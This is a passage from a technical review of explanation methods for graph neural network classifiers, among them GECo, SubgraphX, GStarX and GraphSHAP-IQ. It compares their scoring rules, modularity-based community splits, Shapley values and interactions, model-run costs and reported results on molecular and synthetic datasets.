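In the second row, all three communities strongly support the class, but GECo would mark only one, suggesting that the other two don't matter. In the third row, it marks a community that is evidence against the class. This could happen when the prediction depends on a combination, as in the fluoride–carbonyl task, where neither group is enough alone. The fixed threshold returns nothing in that case, correctly indicating that no single community supports the prediction.

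The last two rows give an empty explanation because no value can exceed the mean when all values are equal. For example, if the nodes of the two triangles have the same features, the isolated runs receive identical inputs and return identical probabilities, so GECo keeps neither triangle. A molecule made of two equal halves could cause the same problem. A single community arises whenever no division has a positive Q, as in a star, where each outer node's only neighbour is the centre.

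The mean rule has the practical advantage of never returning the whole graph, because at least one community always scores at or below the mean. A fixed threshold can mark every community, as it does in the second row. The threshold's results also depend on the reference output and on how confident the model is, whereas the mean rule needs neither a reference nor a calibrated model.

A sensible compromise would be to report every community's evidence score and use the fixed threshold only to decide which communities to highlight. If the highlighted part of the graph is too large, the user can highlight only the few highest-scoring communities and state that others also passed the threshold.

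### Experiments on ten datasets

Calderaro and colleagues tested GECo on the six artificial and four molecular datasets described earlier. They used a three-layer classifier with a mean readout, whose node vectors had 20 numbers for the artificial graphs and 64 for the molecules. They trained it on 100 random splits of each dataset, with 80% of the graphs for training and 20% for testing, and explained the test graphs. They compared GECo with PGMExplainer, PGExplainer, GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and a random baseline that marks each node with probability 0.5.

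The journal version by Amato and colleagues adds a fifth competing method, TAGE, which trains an explainer that isn't tied to one task. It also adds a robust form of fidelity that deletes edges at random. The fidelity and overlap scores of the other methods are the same as in the preprint, although the running times on Benzene differ, so the journal version is not an independent test.

The table gives Fid+ and graph explanation accuracy, which is the overlap with the ground-truth explanation. Higher is better for both. "Best rival" is the highest value among the five other methods on that dataset. In the dataset names, "ba" and "er" stand for Barabási–Albert and Erdős–Rényi backgrounds.

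| Dataset | Fid+, GECo | Fid+, random | Fid+, best rival | Overlap, GECo | Overlap, random | Overlap, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ba_house_cycle | 0.929 | 0.411 | 0.478 | 0.305 | 0.145 | 0.269 |
| ba_cycle_wheel | 0.607 | 0.297 | 0.499 | 0.553 | 0.172 | 0.380 |
| ba_cycle_wheel_grid | 0.887 | 0.467 | 0.664 | 0.561 | 0.185 | 0.527 |
| er_house_cycle | 0.791 | 0.368 | 0.471 | 0.391 | 0.154 | 0.265 |
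| er_cycle_wheel | 0.866 | 0.348 | 0.466 | 0.407 | 0.170 | 0.263 |
| er_cycle_wheel_grid | 0.915 | 0.520 | 0.648 | 0.510 | 0.185 | 0.378 |
| Benzene | 0.710 | 0.437 | 0.507 | 0.236 | 0.111 | 0.184 |
| Fluoride–Carbonyl | 0.615 | 0.173 | 0.588 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.058 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.481 | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| Alkane–Carbonyl | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.045 |

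GECo has the best Fid+ on nine of the ten datasets and the lowest Fid− on all ten. Its Fid− is 0.000 on ba_house_cycle and never exceeds 0.021.

The near-zero Fid− is almost guaranteed by the choice of classifier. With a mean readout and two classes, a graph's log-odds for the predicted class is the average of one term per node. If cutting the graph changed nothing inside the communities, the log-odds of the whole graph would be the average of the communities' log-odds, weighted by size. GECo keeps the top-ranked communities, so their average would be at least as high as that of the whole graph, and the predicted label would stay the same. Cutting does change the node vectors, but cutting between communities keeps the change small. Fid+ has no such guarantee, since the remaining communities may still favour the predicted class on average. The Fid+ of 0.929 on ba_house_cycle is therefore the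 stronger result.

Large explanations also tend to score higher on Fid+, and the comparison didn't control for size. On ba_house_cycle, PGMExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX all had a lower Fid+ than the random masks, which delete half the nodes. GECo's masks may have been large too. The house has five nodes and the cycle has six, in graphs of about 30. If GECo always marked the entire motif, an overlap of 0.305 would mean it marked about 18 nodes. If it marked fewer, it must often have missed part of the motif. Either way, removing its explanation changed the label in 93% of the graphs, even though the explanation didn't isolate the house or the cycle.

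### The weak results on molecules

On Mutagenicity, removing GECo's explanation changed the label in 48% of the molecules, while removing random atoms changed it in 56%. Fid+ is a poor guide to which atoms matter here because the classifier responds so strongly to random deletions. On the robust version of Fid+, GECo scored 0.666 and the random masks 0.480, so which one scores higher depends on how the evaluator deletes the explanation. GECo's overlap with the known toxic groups was only 0.111, but that was more than three times the overlap of the random masks.

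The overlap scores on the molecular datasets understate how well the explanations match the ground truth, because every molecule without a ground-truth explanation counts as zero. If half the molecules had none, a perfect explainer would score 0.5. On Fluoride–Carbonyl, GECo scores 0.038, which is close to the 0.034 of the random masks and below PGExplainer (0.058) and TAGE (0.046). Amato and colleagues write that GECo's overlap was always higher than its rivals', which is wrong for this dataset.

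A rough calculation can correct for the molecules that count as zero. A random half of a 21-atom molecule has an overlap of about 0.12 with a three-atom explanation (one fluorine and the two carbonyl atoms). An average of 0.034 then suggests that only about a quarter of the molecules have both groups. GECo's overlap on those molecules would be about 0.14, which is still low.

The Benzene results also imply that the classifier labelled many fragments without a benzene ring as "benzene". Deleting atoms can't create a benzene ring, so a classifier that followed the rule exactly would never change its label on a molecule without one, and its Fid+ could not exceed the share of molecules with a ring. A random mask leaves all six atoms of a ring in place only once in 64 tries, so such a classifier would change its label on nearly every molecule with a ring. The random masks changed the label in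 44% of the molecules, so not many more than 44% could have a ring. But GECo's Fid+ was 0.710, well above that limit.

GECo may be describing the model correctly here. For a molecule without a ring, it marks the communities that the classifier scores highest for "no ring" and leaves unmarked those it scores as most like a ring. This helps find faults in the model, but it would mislead a chemist who took the marked atoms as the reason the molecule has no ring.

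### Speed

Amato and colleagues report that GECo took under 3 seconds per test graph on ba_cycle_wheel, compared with about 7 for TAGE and over 100 for SubgraphX. The "per graph" unit is doubtful, because they also report about 18 seconds for the whole Benzene dataset. Its test sets have 2,400 molecules, so each molecule would take less than a hundredth of a second. The 3 seconds may be the time for a whole test set of 200 graphs. The ranking is plausible either way, because GECo runs the classifier only once per community and trains nothing.

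### When a community matches the motif

The greedy algorithm finds communities using only the edges, not the node features or the classifier, so the same graph is divided the same way for every model. This makes explanations of two models easy to compare, and nobody can adjust the communities to suit a preferred answer. But the communities match the part of the graph a model uses only if that part is a dense group of nodes with few outside connections.

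The formula for ΔQ shows when this works. Merging two communities joined by one edge raises Q if the product of their total degrees is below 2L. Suppose a house is attached by one edge to a tree of 25 nodes. The graph has 31 edges and the house has a total degree of 13, so the house merges with a neighbouring community only if that community's total degree is below 62/13 ≈ 4.8. It may gain a node or two, but larger neighbouring communities stay separate. GECo can then mark the house and little else, provided that the classifier gives the isolated house a high probability.

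GECo can also mark several communities that don't touch, which suits tasks where the label depends on two separate groups. Amato and colleagues show an Alkane–Carbonyl molecule in which it marked two unconnected parts.

Because 2L grows with the graph, the same small group can be its own community in a small graph and part of a bigger one in a large graph. Fortunato and Barthélemy call this the resolution limit. Their example is a ring of 30 groups of five nodes, where every node is linked to all others in its group and a single edge joins each group to the next. The obvious division into 30 communities has a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888. An explainer that used these pairs would have to mark two groups even if the classifier responded to only one. More generally, two equal groups with one edge between them, and one edge each to the rest of the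 graph, merge when each has fewer than √(L/2) edges inside.

This limit matters even in graphs as small as molecules, because their important groups can fall below it. The Mutagenicity molecules have about 30 bonds on average (the papers' figure of 61 edges appears to count each bond twice), so the limit is about 3.9 bonds, and a nitro group, NO₂, has only two. The nitro group's total degree is 5, so it merges with any neighbouring community whose total degree is below 12. That includes a short carbon chain, but not a benzene ring with four hydrogen atoms, which has a total degree of 22. The algorithm could therefore isolate the nitro group in one molecule and merge it into a larger community in another, even if the classifier treats the group the same way in both.

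A fluorine atom has only one bond, and a node with a single edge always joins its neighbour's community. This follows from the formula, because the neighbour's total degree is always below 2L. So GECo can't mark a fluorine atom alone. If a molecule of about 20 atoms divides into four communities of five, marking the two that contain the fluorine and the carbonyl group gives at most three correct atoms out of ten, an overlap of 0.30.

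Community detection can also split sparse motifs. Benzene without its hydrogen atoms is a ring of six nodes. Its Q is 0 as one community and 0.167 when divided into either two chains of three atoms or three pairs. All the possible first merges tie, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. Clauset and colleagues found that ties made little difference in practice, but their network contained 409,687 Amazon products. Either split of the ring produces identical pieces, so GECo returns an empty explanation for benzene, the simplest molecule that contains the ring.

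A ring is less likely to be split between communities in a larger molecule. Dividing a ring into two halves removes two edges from the inside of a community, which raises Q only if the product of the halves' total degrees is above 4L. In a molecule with 22 bonds, typical of the Benzene dataset, 4L is 88 and the product can be at most 81, so this split would lower Q. Fused rings remain a problem because each atom can belong to only one community. The two rings of naphthalene share two atoms, so separating the rings leaves at least one of them incomplete.

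The results on the artificial datasets are partly consistent with this. GECo's overlap is higher when the motifs include the dense wheel than when they are a house and a six-node cycle (0.553 compared with 0.305 on Barabási–Albert backgrounds). The wheel is also the largest of these motifs, with eight nodes, which raises the overlap of any mask. But the overlap of random masks rose only from 0.145 to 0.172, so size explains just part of the difference.

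### Does the detection algorithm matter?

Calderaro and colleagues left the effect of the community detection algorithm for future work, and Amato and colleagues later found that the choice has little influence on GECo. This is reassuring for users who have a different algorithm, but it doesn't remove the problems of splitting and swallowing, because many algorithms try to maximise modularity. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants*, a 2015 review, covers greedy, spectral and annealing methods that do this. They differ in how close they get to the best Q, but all of them would lose a nitro group that is too small to be its own community in the best division. Amato and colleagues name better resolution as an aim for later versions.

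A user can vary the size of the communities. In NetworkX, resolution values above 1 favour smaller communities, and setting a minimum number of communities can prevent the algorithm from returning only one. Running GECo at two or three settings takes little compute. If the same atoms appear in the explanation each time, the explanation probably doesn't depend on where the algorithm drew the community boundaries.

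Communities have also been used as the standard for judging explanations. Das and Heindorf (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, used Louvain, another greedy modularity method, to obtain ground-truth patterns for real datasets. On the molecular dataset MUTAG, they counted how many of these patterns appeared in the graphs their explainer generated for each class. This may be acceptable for a generator that doesn't use communities itself, but the test would be circular for GECo, which can only return communities and so would agree with the standard whatever the classifier had learned.

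### Granular balls

SeeExplainer (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*) also divides the graph into separate pieces before scoring. It picks the √n nodes with the highest degrees as centres and assigns every other node to one of them by searching outwards. It then splits a piece, or "granular ball", around its two best-connected nodes if the edge-to-node ratios of the two resulting parts add up to more than the ratio of the original piece.

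This rule tends to produce small pieces because it compares the sum of the two parts' ratios with the single ratio of the whole. A ring of six nodes has a ratio of 6/6 = 1, but its two halves have 2/3 each, or 1.33 in total, so the ring splits. A house has a ratio of 1.2 and stays whole. Its two best-connected nodes are both in the triangle, so splitting around them gives a path of three nodes and an edge, which total only 2/3 + 1/2 ≈ 1.17. A nitro group also stays whole, since its ratio of 2/3 is more than the 1/2 that a split would give, and so does any group in which all nodes are linked to each other. Granular balls therefore suit small chemical groups better than modularity does, but they break up rings such as benzene.

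The scoring also differs from GECo's. SeeExplainer removes each ball from the graph and measures how much the logit of the true class falls. It does the same for each edge between balls, then keeps all balls and edges whose effect exceeds the average effect of removing a single edge. Chen, Xia and colleagues want to capture cases where edges matter jointly, such as the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group, whose combined effect can exceed the sum of their separate effects. Their threshold doesn't test for this, because a ball with four edges would pass even if each edge had half the average effect and the effects just added up to twice the average. Comparing each ball's effect with the sum of its own edges' separate effects would test for it.

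SeeExplainer had the best fidelity (Fid+ minus Fid−, in percentage points) on all ten real datasets, with two types of GNN. With a graph convolutional network on Mutagenicity, it reached 87.7, compared with 57.7 for the best rival, Eig-Search. However, the comparison favours SeeExplainer. Fidelity was averaged over five sparsity levels, from 0.5 to 0.9, at which the rivals had to leave out between half and nine tenths of the graph. SeeExplainer returns the same explanation at every level, whatever its size. Its fidelity is nearly constant for that reason, though Chen, Xia and colleagues present this as a sign of stability.

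Their other experiments are more informative about pieces in general. On MUTAG, with a GNN that uses sums, fidelity fell from 64.2 to 16.1 when they left the edges between balls out of the explanation, and to 11.5 when they left out the balls. Some of the fall comes from making the explanation smaller, but the results suggest that connections between pieces can carry much of the evidence. GECo deletes all such connections when it scores each community alone, and its final explanation includes only those between the communities it keeps. The paper doesn't compare its method with GECo, so it is unclear which way of dividing a graph works better.

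### Chemical fragments

For molecules, a user can score chemical fragments instead of communities, by searching each molecule for known rings and functional groups and treating the remaining atoms as further fragments. Benchmark makers already use such searches to produce ground-truth explanations. A chemist can act on a score of +3 for a nitro group more easily than on a score for a nine-atom community that includes the group. Fragments also avoid both problems of modularity, because a benzene ring stays in one piece in every molecule and a nitro group isn't merged with the atoms around it.

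However, the list of fragments limits what the explanation can reveal. The two lists of toxic groups used for mutagenicity data differ on carbon rings, and a user who left rings off the list would have no fragment for them. If the classifier relies on an accidental regularity, such as the length of a carbon chain, its effect may be spread over several fragments with modest scores. Communities are not biased towards known chemistry, so scoring both fragments and communities would be a useful check.

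Small fragments also need to be scored by removing them from the molecule. An isolated fluorine atom is a graph with one node and no edges, which is far from the training distribution. Removing the atom leaves a nearly complete molecule, so the score is more reliable. Unlike communities, fragments may overlap. Both rings of naphthalene can be candidates, for example, but their scores then share the evidence from the two atoms the rings have in common.

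## Searching overlapping sub-graphs and dividing credit among parts

GECo and SeeExplainer score each piece with one run of the model, either on the piece alone or on the graph without it. One run is enough when the pieces affect the prediction independently, but it can completely miss a piece's contribution when they don't.

The table gives numbers for two earlier examples. The first molecule has two benzene rings, either of which is enough for the label. The second has a fluoride and a carbonyl group, and the label requires both. The classifier's log-odds are +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", which correspond to probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05.

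| | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with neither part | −3 | −3 |
| Log-odds with one part | +3 | −3 |
| Log-odds with both parts | +3 | +3 |
| Isolated score of each part | +6 | 0 |
| Removal score of each part | 0 | +6 |
| Shapley value of each part | +3 | +3 |
| Interaction between the parts | −6 | +6 |

In *GStarX*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) object to scoring nodes one at a time because both kinds of run can miss nodes that matter in combination. The last two rows of the table come from game theory, which treats the parts as players and the model's output as a payoff to divide among them.

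### The Shapley value

For n parts and a payoff v(S) for each set of parts S, the Shapley value of part i (its average contribution over all orders) is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. Two parts have only two orders, so each part's Shapley value is the average of its isolated score and its removal score. This gives 3 in both molecules.

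The 15-node graph has three communities and therefore six orders. The table uses the eight outputs from before, converted to log-odds.

| Order | Step for A | Step for B | Step for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +3.58 | +1.69 | −1.69 |
| A, C, B | +3.58 | +1.79 | −1.79 |
| B, A, C | +3.89 | +1.39 | −1.69 |
| B, C, A | +3.58 | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| C, A, B | +2.60 | +1.79 | −0.81 |
| C, B, A | +3.58 | +0.81 | −0.81 |
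| Average | +3.47 | +1.48 | −1.36 |

The averages, unlike the isolated scores, sum to the whole graph's score of 3.58 (apart from rounding). When computed on probabilities, the Shapley values are 0.63, 0.23 and −0.16, which sum to 0.70. C's value is twice its removal score of −0.08 because adding C when only A or only B is present lowers the probability by 0.30.

Only this way of dividing the payoff has all four properties that Muschalik and colleagues list. The values add up to the total, a part that never changes the output gets zero, interchangeable parts get equal values, and the values for a sum of two payoffs are the sums of the separate values.

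### Interactions

An interaction term tells the two molecules apart, which their equal Shapley values cannot do. For parts i and j and a set T of other parts that are already present, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)$$

A positive value means the two parts contribute more together than separately (synergy), and a negative value means they are redundant. The two benzene rings get 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6, and the fluoride and carbonyl get 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +6. With more than two parts, the usual summary is a weighted average over all sets T. In the 15-node graph, this average is +0.64 for A and B, −0.64 for A and C, and −0.24 for B and C. All are small compared with A's value of 3.47, so the three Shapley values describe this graph fairly well.

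A check that needs fewer model runs treats a piece and the rest of the graph as the two parts. Their interaction is the removal score minus the isolated score, which is 0 for A, +0.41 for B and −0.88 for C. This takes only two runs per piece, plus runs for the reference and the whole graph, but it can fail. Suppose a label requires any two of three groups and the molecule has all three. Neither adding one group alone nor removing one has any effect, so both scores are zero for every group. The Shapley value instead gives each group a third of the total.

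### How SubgraphX searches

There are few communities to score because they do not overlap. The number of connected sub-graphs, which can overlap, depends heavily on the shape of the graph. A chain of 30 nodes has 465, while a star with 30 nodes has more than 500 million. SubgraphX therefore searches for a good sub-graph instead of scoring them all.

It uses Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from game-playing programs. The root of the tree is the whole graph, and each branch removes one node and its edges. If the removal splits the graph, only the largest connected part remains. A walk down the tree ends when the sub-graph is within the size limit. At each step the algorithm chooses the removal a with the highest value of

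$$Q(a) + \lambda\,R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1+C(a)}$$

R(a) is the score of the sub-graph that remains after the removal. Q(a) is the average final score of earlier walks that made the same choice, and C(a) is the number of those walks. The second term shrinks as C(a) grows, so early walks make different removals and later walks mostly repeat the ones that led to high scores. After 20 walks, SubgraphX returns the best sub-graph that any walk ended on.

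The score is a Shapley value in which the whole candidate sub-graph is one player and every other node is a separate player. SubgraphX estimates it by drawing 100 random sets of other nodes, running the model on each set with and without the candidate, and averaging the differences in output. It masks the remaining nodes with zeros in each run. For the average to approximate a Shapley value, the program has to draw the size of each set first and then its members. Including each node by a coin flip would produce mostly medium-sized sets, and the average would estimate the Banzhaf value instead.

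In a network with L layers, only nodes within L steps of the candidate count as players, because more distant nodes exchange no messages with it. This excludes few atoms in a small molecule. With three layers, a ten-atom candidate can reach most of a 25-atom molecule.

The size limit can change which sub-graph the search returns. In the 15-node graph, A and B merged into one player have a Shapley value of 4.84, compared with 3.47 for A alone and 3.58 for the whole graph. A search over unions of communities would return A and B together, which have 11 nodes, but it would return only A if the limit were ten nodes. The user has to choose this limit without knowing how large the right explanation is.

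Treating the candidate as one player also changes how much credit it gets. In the molecule with two benzene rings, suppose a ring counts only if all six of its atoms are present. When one ring is the candidate, the other ring's atoms are six separate players. The candidate adds nothing only if all six come before it, which happens in one out of seven orderings, so its value is 6 × 6/7 ≈ 5.1 instead of 3. This helps SubgraphX find redundant parts, but the two rings' scores no longer divide the credit between them, because they add up to more than the total.

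### Results and cost of SubgraphX

The SubgraphX paper compares its method with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, and a variant that runs the same search but scores each candidate by running the model on it alone. SubgraphX had the best Fid+ in five of six dataset-model combinations. On MUTAG, it marked carbon rings in two mutagenic molecules, which the paper counts as a success because chemists associate such rings with mutagenicity. But Zhang and colleagues found carbon rings in both classes of that dataset, so a marked ring is weak evidence that the explainer found what the model uses.

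The next table shows the average time and Fid+ on 50 molecules of about 25 atoms from BBBP, a dataset of compounds labeled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood.

| Method | Time per molecule | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with exact Shapley values | more than 10 hours | – |
| Tree search, 1,000 samples from all nodes | 865 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX, 100 samples from nearby nodes | 78 s | 0.55 |
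| GNNExplainer | 16 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

SubgraphX is 11 times faster than the search that samples from all nodes, but it also uses a tenth of the samples, which explains nearly all of the difference. The comparison does not show whether 100 samples from all nodes would have worked just as well.

SubgraphX considers removing at most 12 nodes at each step, and the choice of nodes also affects its running time and Fid+. Starting with the least connected nodes took 107 seconds per molecule and gave a Fid+ of 0.66, while starting with the most connected took 22 seconds and gave 0.61. Removing a highly connected node often splits the graph, so the search reaches the size limit in fewer steps but skips many sub-graphs.

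Reducing a 30-atom molecule to ten atoms takes up to 20 removals. With 12 candidates per step and 200 runs per candidate, the first walk alone can need 48,000 runs of the model. Running times therefore vary widely. *EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 420 seconds per molecule on Mutagenicity, with a standard deviation of 656 seconds.

Finally, SubgraphX can return only one connected sub-graph. If a molecule has two separate nitro groups, the sub-graph must either leave one out or include the atoms between them.

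### Values that take account of edges

The Shapley formula weights a set of nodes only by its size, whether or not the nodes are linked. Zhang and colleagues argue that this suits graphs badly. Their example is a sentence graph that contains "good" and "not a bad way", where "not" is linked to "good" only through "bad". The Shapley value still counts the set that contains "not" and "good" without "bad", which lowers the score of "good".

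GStarX uses the Hamiache–Navarro value instead. Each connected set of nodes starts with the model's probability on that set alone, minus the average probability over the dataset. It then gains 1% of the surplus it would create with each neighbouring node, which is the value of the set and the neighbour together minus their separate values. A set whose nodes are not all connected gets the sum of its connected parts' values. The procedure repeats until the values stop changing, and the final value of each single node is its score.

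GStarX can give too much credit to nodes that merely connect others. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a chain, and the label requires nodes 1 and 3, together worth 6, while node 2 is irrelevant. The Shapley values are 3, 0 and 3, but the Hamiache–Navarro values, which GStarX uses, are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, because nodes 1 and 3 get credit for their combination only through sets that include node 2. An atom that merely connects a fluoride to a carbonyl could therefore score higher than either group. GStarX seems better suited to labels that depend on adjacent nodes than to labels that depend on combinations of distant ones.

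The GStarX experiments scored explanations by a harmonic mean of Fid+ and Fid−, adjusted for the size of the explanation. GStarX averaged 0.573 over six datasets, compared with 0.557 for SubgraphX and 0.511 for GraphSVX, which estimates Shapley values for single nodes. GStarX scored highest on four datasets, with its largest lead on MUTAG (0.617 to 0.525), but SubgraphX scored higher on BA-2Motifs and BBBP. Each figure is the best of eight sparsity levels, so a user who must fix the level in advance may see lower scores. On BBBP, GStarX took 31 seconds per molecule and SubgraphX took 76.

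In one MUTAG molecule, GStarX marked only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups, without the nitrogen. The model assigned a higher probability of "mutagenic" to these atoms alone than to the complete nitro groups or the whole molecule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the oxygen alone is enough for the model's prediction. They may be right, but a few oxygen atoms without bonds are unlike any training molecule, so the model's output for them is weak evidence.

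*Explainable Graph Neural Networks via Structural Externalities* (2025) also adapts the Shapley value to graphs. Its method, GraphEXT, uses a version with externalities, in which the worth of a group of nodes can depend on how the other nodes are grouped.

### Exact interactions with a linear readout

Calculating interactions among 30 atoms exactly would normally take 2³⁰ model runs, about a billion. Muschalik and colleagues' GraphSHAP-IQ gets the same exact answer with far fewer runs when the readout is a sum or mean and the last layer is linear.

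In such a model, the logit is a sum with one term per node, and each node's term depends only on the nodes within its message-passing range. A set of nodes can therefore have a joint effect only if all of them are in range of the same node. For every other set, the joint effect is exactly zero, so the model doesn't have to be run to find it. A chain of ten nodes has 1,024 sets of nodes, but only 36 can have a joint effect in a model with one layer, 112 with two layers and 320 with three. For a mutagenic molecule of 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 model runs.

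The saving depends on how many neighbours each node has and how many layers the model has. On Mutagenicity, the method reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 100,000 with one layer but only about 100 with three. It is therefore much less practical for a three-layer classifier like the one Calderaro and colleagues used.

The results also show why single-atom scores can miss a pattern. In a benzene molecule of 21 atoms, the six carbon atoms of the ring had the largest positive joint effect. In the mutagenic molecule, interactions along the bonds of the nitro groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms did alone.

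By the same theory, the interaction in log-odds may not show that a model requires two distant groups together. Suppose a fluoride and a carbonyl are too far apart for any node to receive messages from both. With a linear readout and masked features, each group adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, for instance 6. If the log-odds start at −9, they are −3 with one group and +3 with both, so the model requires both even though the interaction is zero. In probability, the outputs are about 0.0001 with neither group, 0.05 with one and 0.95 with both, and the interaction is +0.86. A zero interaction in log-odds means that the groups' effects add up, and the user still has to check the predicted labels to see whether one group is enough.

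Probabilities do not add up in this way, because the softmax mixes the contributions of all nodes. SubgraphX measures changes in probability, so ignoring distant nodes is only an approximation for this method, even with a linear readout. A readout with several layers also mixes node contributions in the logits. When Muschalik and colleagues compared linear and two-layer readouts on Mutagenicity, the two-layer readout produced interactions between atoms that were out of each other's reach. The effects of single atoms and pairs were similar in both models and highlighted the nitro group.

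### Scoring edges and messages

Some methods score edges instead of nodes. A node-based explanation that includes three mutually linked nodes must include all three edges between them, while an edge-based explanation can include just two if only those matter. It can also include several separate groups of edges.

*GNNShap* (Akkas and Azad, 2024) estimates a Shapley value for every edge. It draws at least 10,000 random sets of edges and runs the model on them in large batches on a GPU. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's output from the edges present, and the regression coefficients approximate the Shapley values. GNNShap samples sets of every size, whereas GraphSVX draws mainly very small and very large ones.

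On Cora, GNNShap explained 100 predictions in 6.7 seconds, while GraphSVX took 908 seconds. Removing the ten highest-scoring edges lowered the probability by 0.206 for GNNShap and 0.178 for GraphSVX. Drawing 50,000 sets instead of 10,000 made almost no difference. But all the experiments explained labels of single nodes, where edges that cannot send a message to the node are excluded. When the label belongs to the whole graph, every edge can matter. GNNShap scored an average of 159 edges per prediction on Cora. Most molecules have fewer edges than that, so it should be fast enough for them, but its accuracy on molecules is untested.

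EiG-Search deletes each edge in turn, ranks the edges by how far the output falls, and then tests the top two edges, the top three, and so on. It returns the set with the highest value of Fid+ minus Fid−. A molecule with 30 bonds takes about 90 runs of the classifier. Lu and colleagues measured 0.14 seconds per molecule on Mutagenicity, about 3,000 times faster than SubgraphX.

EiG-Search also chooses the size of each explanation automatically, which is useful because a molecule with two nitro groups needs a larger explanation than a molecule with one. It chooses the size by fidelity, which gives it an advantage when methods are also compared on fidelity. Lu and colleagues checked this by adding the same size search to five other methods. All five improved, but EiG-Search still scored higher.

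However, it ranks edges by removing them one at a time. If a molecule has two benzene rings and either is enough for the class, deleting any single bond leaves an intact ring, so every bond scores zero. The ranking is then arbitrary, and the second stage tests only sets that follow it.

*FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness. It builds on *FlowX* (2022), which treats the messages that pass through a GNN as the players. FSX weakens the message on one edge in one layer at a time and measures the change in the logit. The 20% of messages with the largest effects define a key sub-graph. FSX then estimates Shapley-like values for the nodes of that sub-graph from 100 random orders, giving more weight to sets that contain many of the important messages. Because of these weights, the values are not guaranteed to add up to the total.

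In the first stage, Feng and colleagues' algorithm runs the model again for every edge and layer, although they describe this stage as a single forward pass. A molecule with 30 bonds requires 180 runs, given two directions per bond and three layers. They leave out any message that has almost no effect, treating it as redundant or inconsequential. However, a redundant message can still matter, as with the two benzene rings, and the Shapley stage cannot recover parts that the first stage discarded.

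In experiments on two molecular and two text datasets, FSX had a higher Fid+ than FlowX, GNNExplainer, GraphEXT and PGExplainer, and it ran faster. The experiments did not include SubgraphX, GStarX or EiG-Search, so it is unknown how FSX compares with these search methods.

### Letting the user set the priorities

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) lets the user choose how much weight to give fidelity, interpretability and stability. Fidelity is the characterization score, interpretability is how well the explanation matches a list of familiar patterns supplied by the user, and stability is how similar it is to explanations of slightly altered graphs. Like SubgraphX, the method uses Monte Carlo tree search, but it builds the sub-graph by adding nodes rather than cutting the graph down.

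The comparison with SubgraphX produced mixed results. The new method had higher fidelity on MUTAG at every size limit from 6 to 12 edges, while SubgraphX had higher fidelity on BAMultiShapes, another artificial dataset. On BA-2Motifs, SubgraphX had higher fidelity at limits of 6 and 8 edges and lower fidelity at 10 and 12. The planted patterns in BA-2Motifs have five or six edges, so SubgraphX did best when the limit was close to their size. The new method optimises fidelity directly, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

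Growing the sub-graph is faster when the explanation is small. On MUTAG, the new method was 1.9 times as fast as SubgraphX at a limit of 12 edges and 3.9 times as fast at 6.

On MUTAG, fidelity fell as Verma and colleagues raised the interpretability weight, which favours familiar patterns. The explanation therefore moved towards what a chemist expects and away from what the model uses. Setting the weight to zero did not measurably reduce fidelity, so zero is probably the right setting for explaining the model.

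### When several motifs give the same label

Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, prove that some explainers cannot handle alternative motifs well. They call an explainer local if its decision about each node depends only on the graph within r steps of that node. PGExplainer is local because the node vectors it uses contain information only from nearby nodes.

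The theorem concerns a label that is positive when a graph contains at least one of several motifs. It assumes that the motifs occur independently in a random background and lie more than r steps apart. The ideal explanation is small but keeps the label, and its average size may not exceed the size of the largest motif. If keeping the label is weighted heavily enough, no local explainer is optimal.

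Intuitively, the explanation has room for only one motif, and choosing it requires information about which motifs are present elsewhere in the graph. A local rule lacks that information, so it makes the same decision about a nitro group whether or not the molecule also has an NH₂ group. Huang and colleagues also prove that a combination of local explainers can be optimal if the choice among them is based on the whole graph. The combination needs at most as many local explainers as there are motifs.

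Huang and colleagues' method trains several copies of PGExplainer's network, plus one network that takes the whole graph as input and weights the copies' outputs. On MUTAG, which they treat as having two motifs, the AUC was 0.77 with one copy, 0.80 with two and 0.92 with ten. Under the theorem, two copies should be enough, so most of the gain must have another cause. They suggest that the extra copies compensate for information lost during message passing. On BA-2Motifs, they report an AUC of 0.82 in one table but no more than 0.59 for any number of copies in another, so that result is hard to use.

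The same problem affects isolated runs. Two identical rings get identical scores, so any threshold keeps both or neither. SubgraphX compares candidates across the whole graph and can return just one ring, but its choice between them is arbitrary. Listing the runner-up and its score would show the user that a second ring also supports the label.

### Choosing a method

Running the model takes up most of the computation in all these methods. The table gives the rough number of runs for a three-layer classifier and a molecule with 30 atoms and 30 bonds. The GraphSHAP-IQ figure instead comes from the published 30-atom example.

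| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Isolated and removal runs for five pieces | 12 |
| All combinations of five pieces | 32 |
| EiG-Search | about 90 |
| FSX, if the key sub-graph has 12 atoms | about 1,400 |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | 7,693 |
| GNNShap | 10,000 or more |
| SubgraphX, first of 20 walks, limit of ten atoms | up to 48,000 |
| All combinations of 30 atoms | about 1 billion |

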